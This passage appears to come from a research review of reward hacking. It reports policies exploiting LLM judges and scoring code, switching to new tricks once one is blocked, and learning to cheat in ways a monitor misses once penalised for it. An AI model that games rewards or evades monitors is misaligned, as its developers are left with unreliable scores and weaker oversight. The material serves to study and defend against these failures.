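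The original policy used any of the 14 tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Even a judge that accepted every trick would have rewarded them fewer than 0.03 times per step, and the three control runs with no added tricks showed no exploitation in 300 steps. This supports the view that training is a weak attacker. The researchers had to fine-tune the policy on examples of the tricks before they could study exploitation.

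After that, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of 33 runs. The first trick to take over had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. All 12 runs used hard problems, where a successful trick was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward. Of two closely related judges, the one with higher ordinary accuracy was exploitable in more runs, because it accepted the relevant tricks more often.

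These results suggest that developers should first fix the errors the policy is already likely to trigger, which is easier than defending against every possible input. But fixing one error may not be enough. In four of the runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one trick, and each time the policy exploited a different one.

Longer training also gives a weak attacker more chances. A trick had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it took over. At 0.03 rewards per step, collecting 234 would take about 7,800 steps, but a larger run can draw many more answers per step. Some policies also find tricks without help, as in the failures that Zhao and colleagues and *Gaia2* report. The KL penalty offers little protection when the starting model already writes the kind of flawed answer the judge overrates.

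### Hacks that fool no learned component

Another objection to emphasising robustness is that the best-documented recent hacks exploit scoring code. If a developer trains agents mainly on tasks with automatic tests, better tests and tighter access controls may prevent more hacking than any improvement to a reward model. The METR cases and the 2026 audits support this.

Developers often need learned models to find reward hacks. METR used one as a monitor to search o3's runs, but it warns against simply penalising a policy whenever the monitor detects cheating. The penalty can train the policy to cheat in ways the monitor misses, because the policy is then optimised against the monitor as it would be against a reward model. METR instead suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then repairing the scoring code. This resembles adversarial training, except that programmers or language models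 patch code instead of an algorithm adjusting a network's weights.

Repairing code has a similar weakness to adversarial training, because agents often find several ways to hack the same task. According to *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, blocking one hack can leave others open. The repairs may also be wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, 61.9% of the new tests that language models wrote rejected the known correct solution. A language-model judge classified seven previously hackable tasks as safe, but when the researchers ran the tests, only one was.
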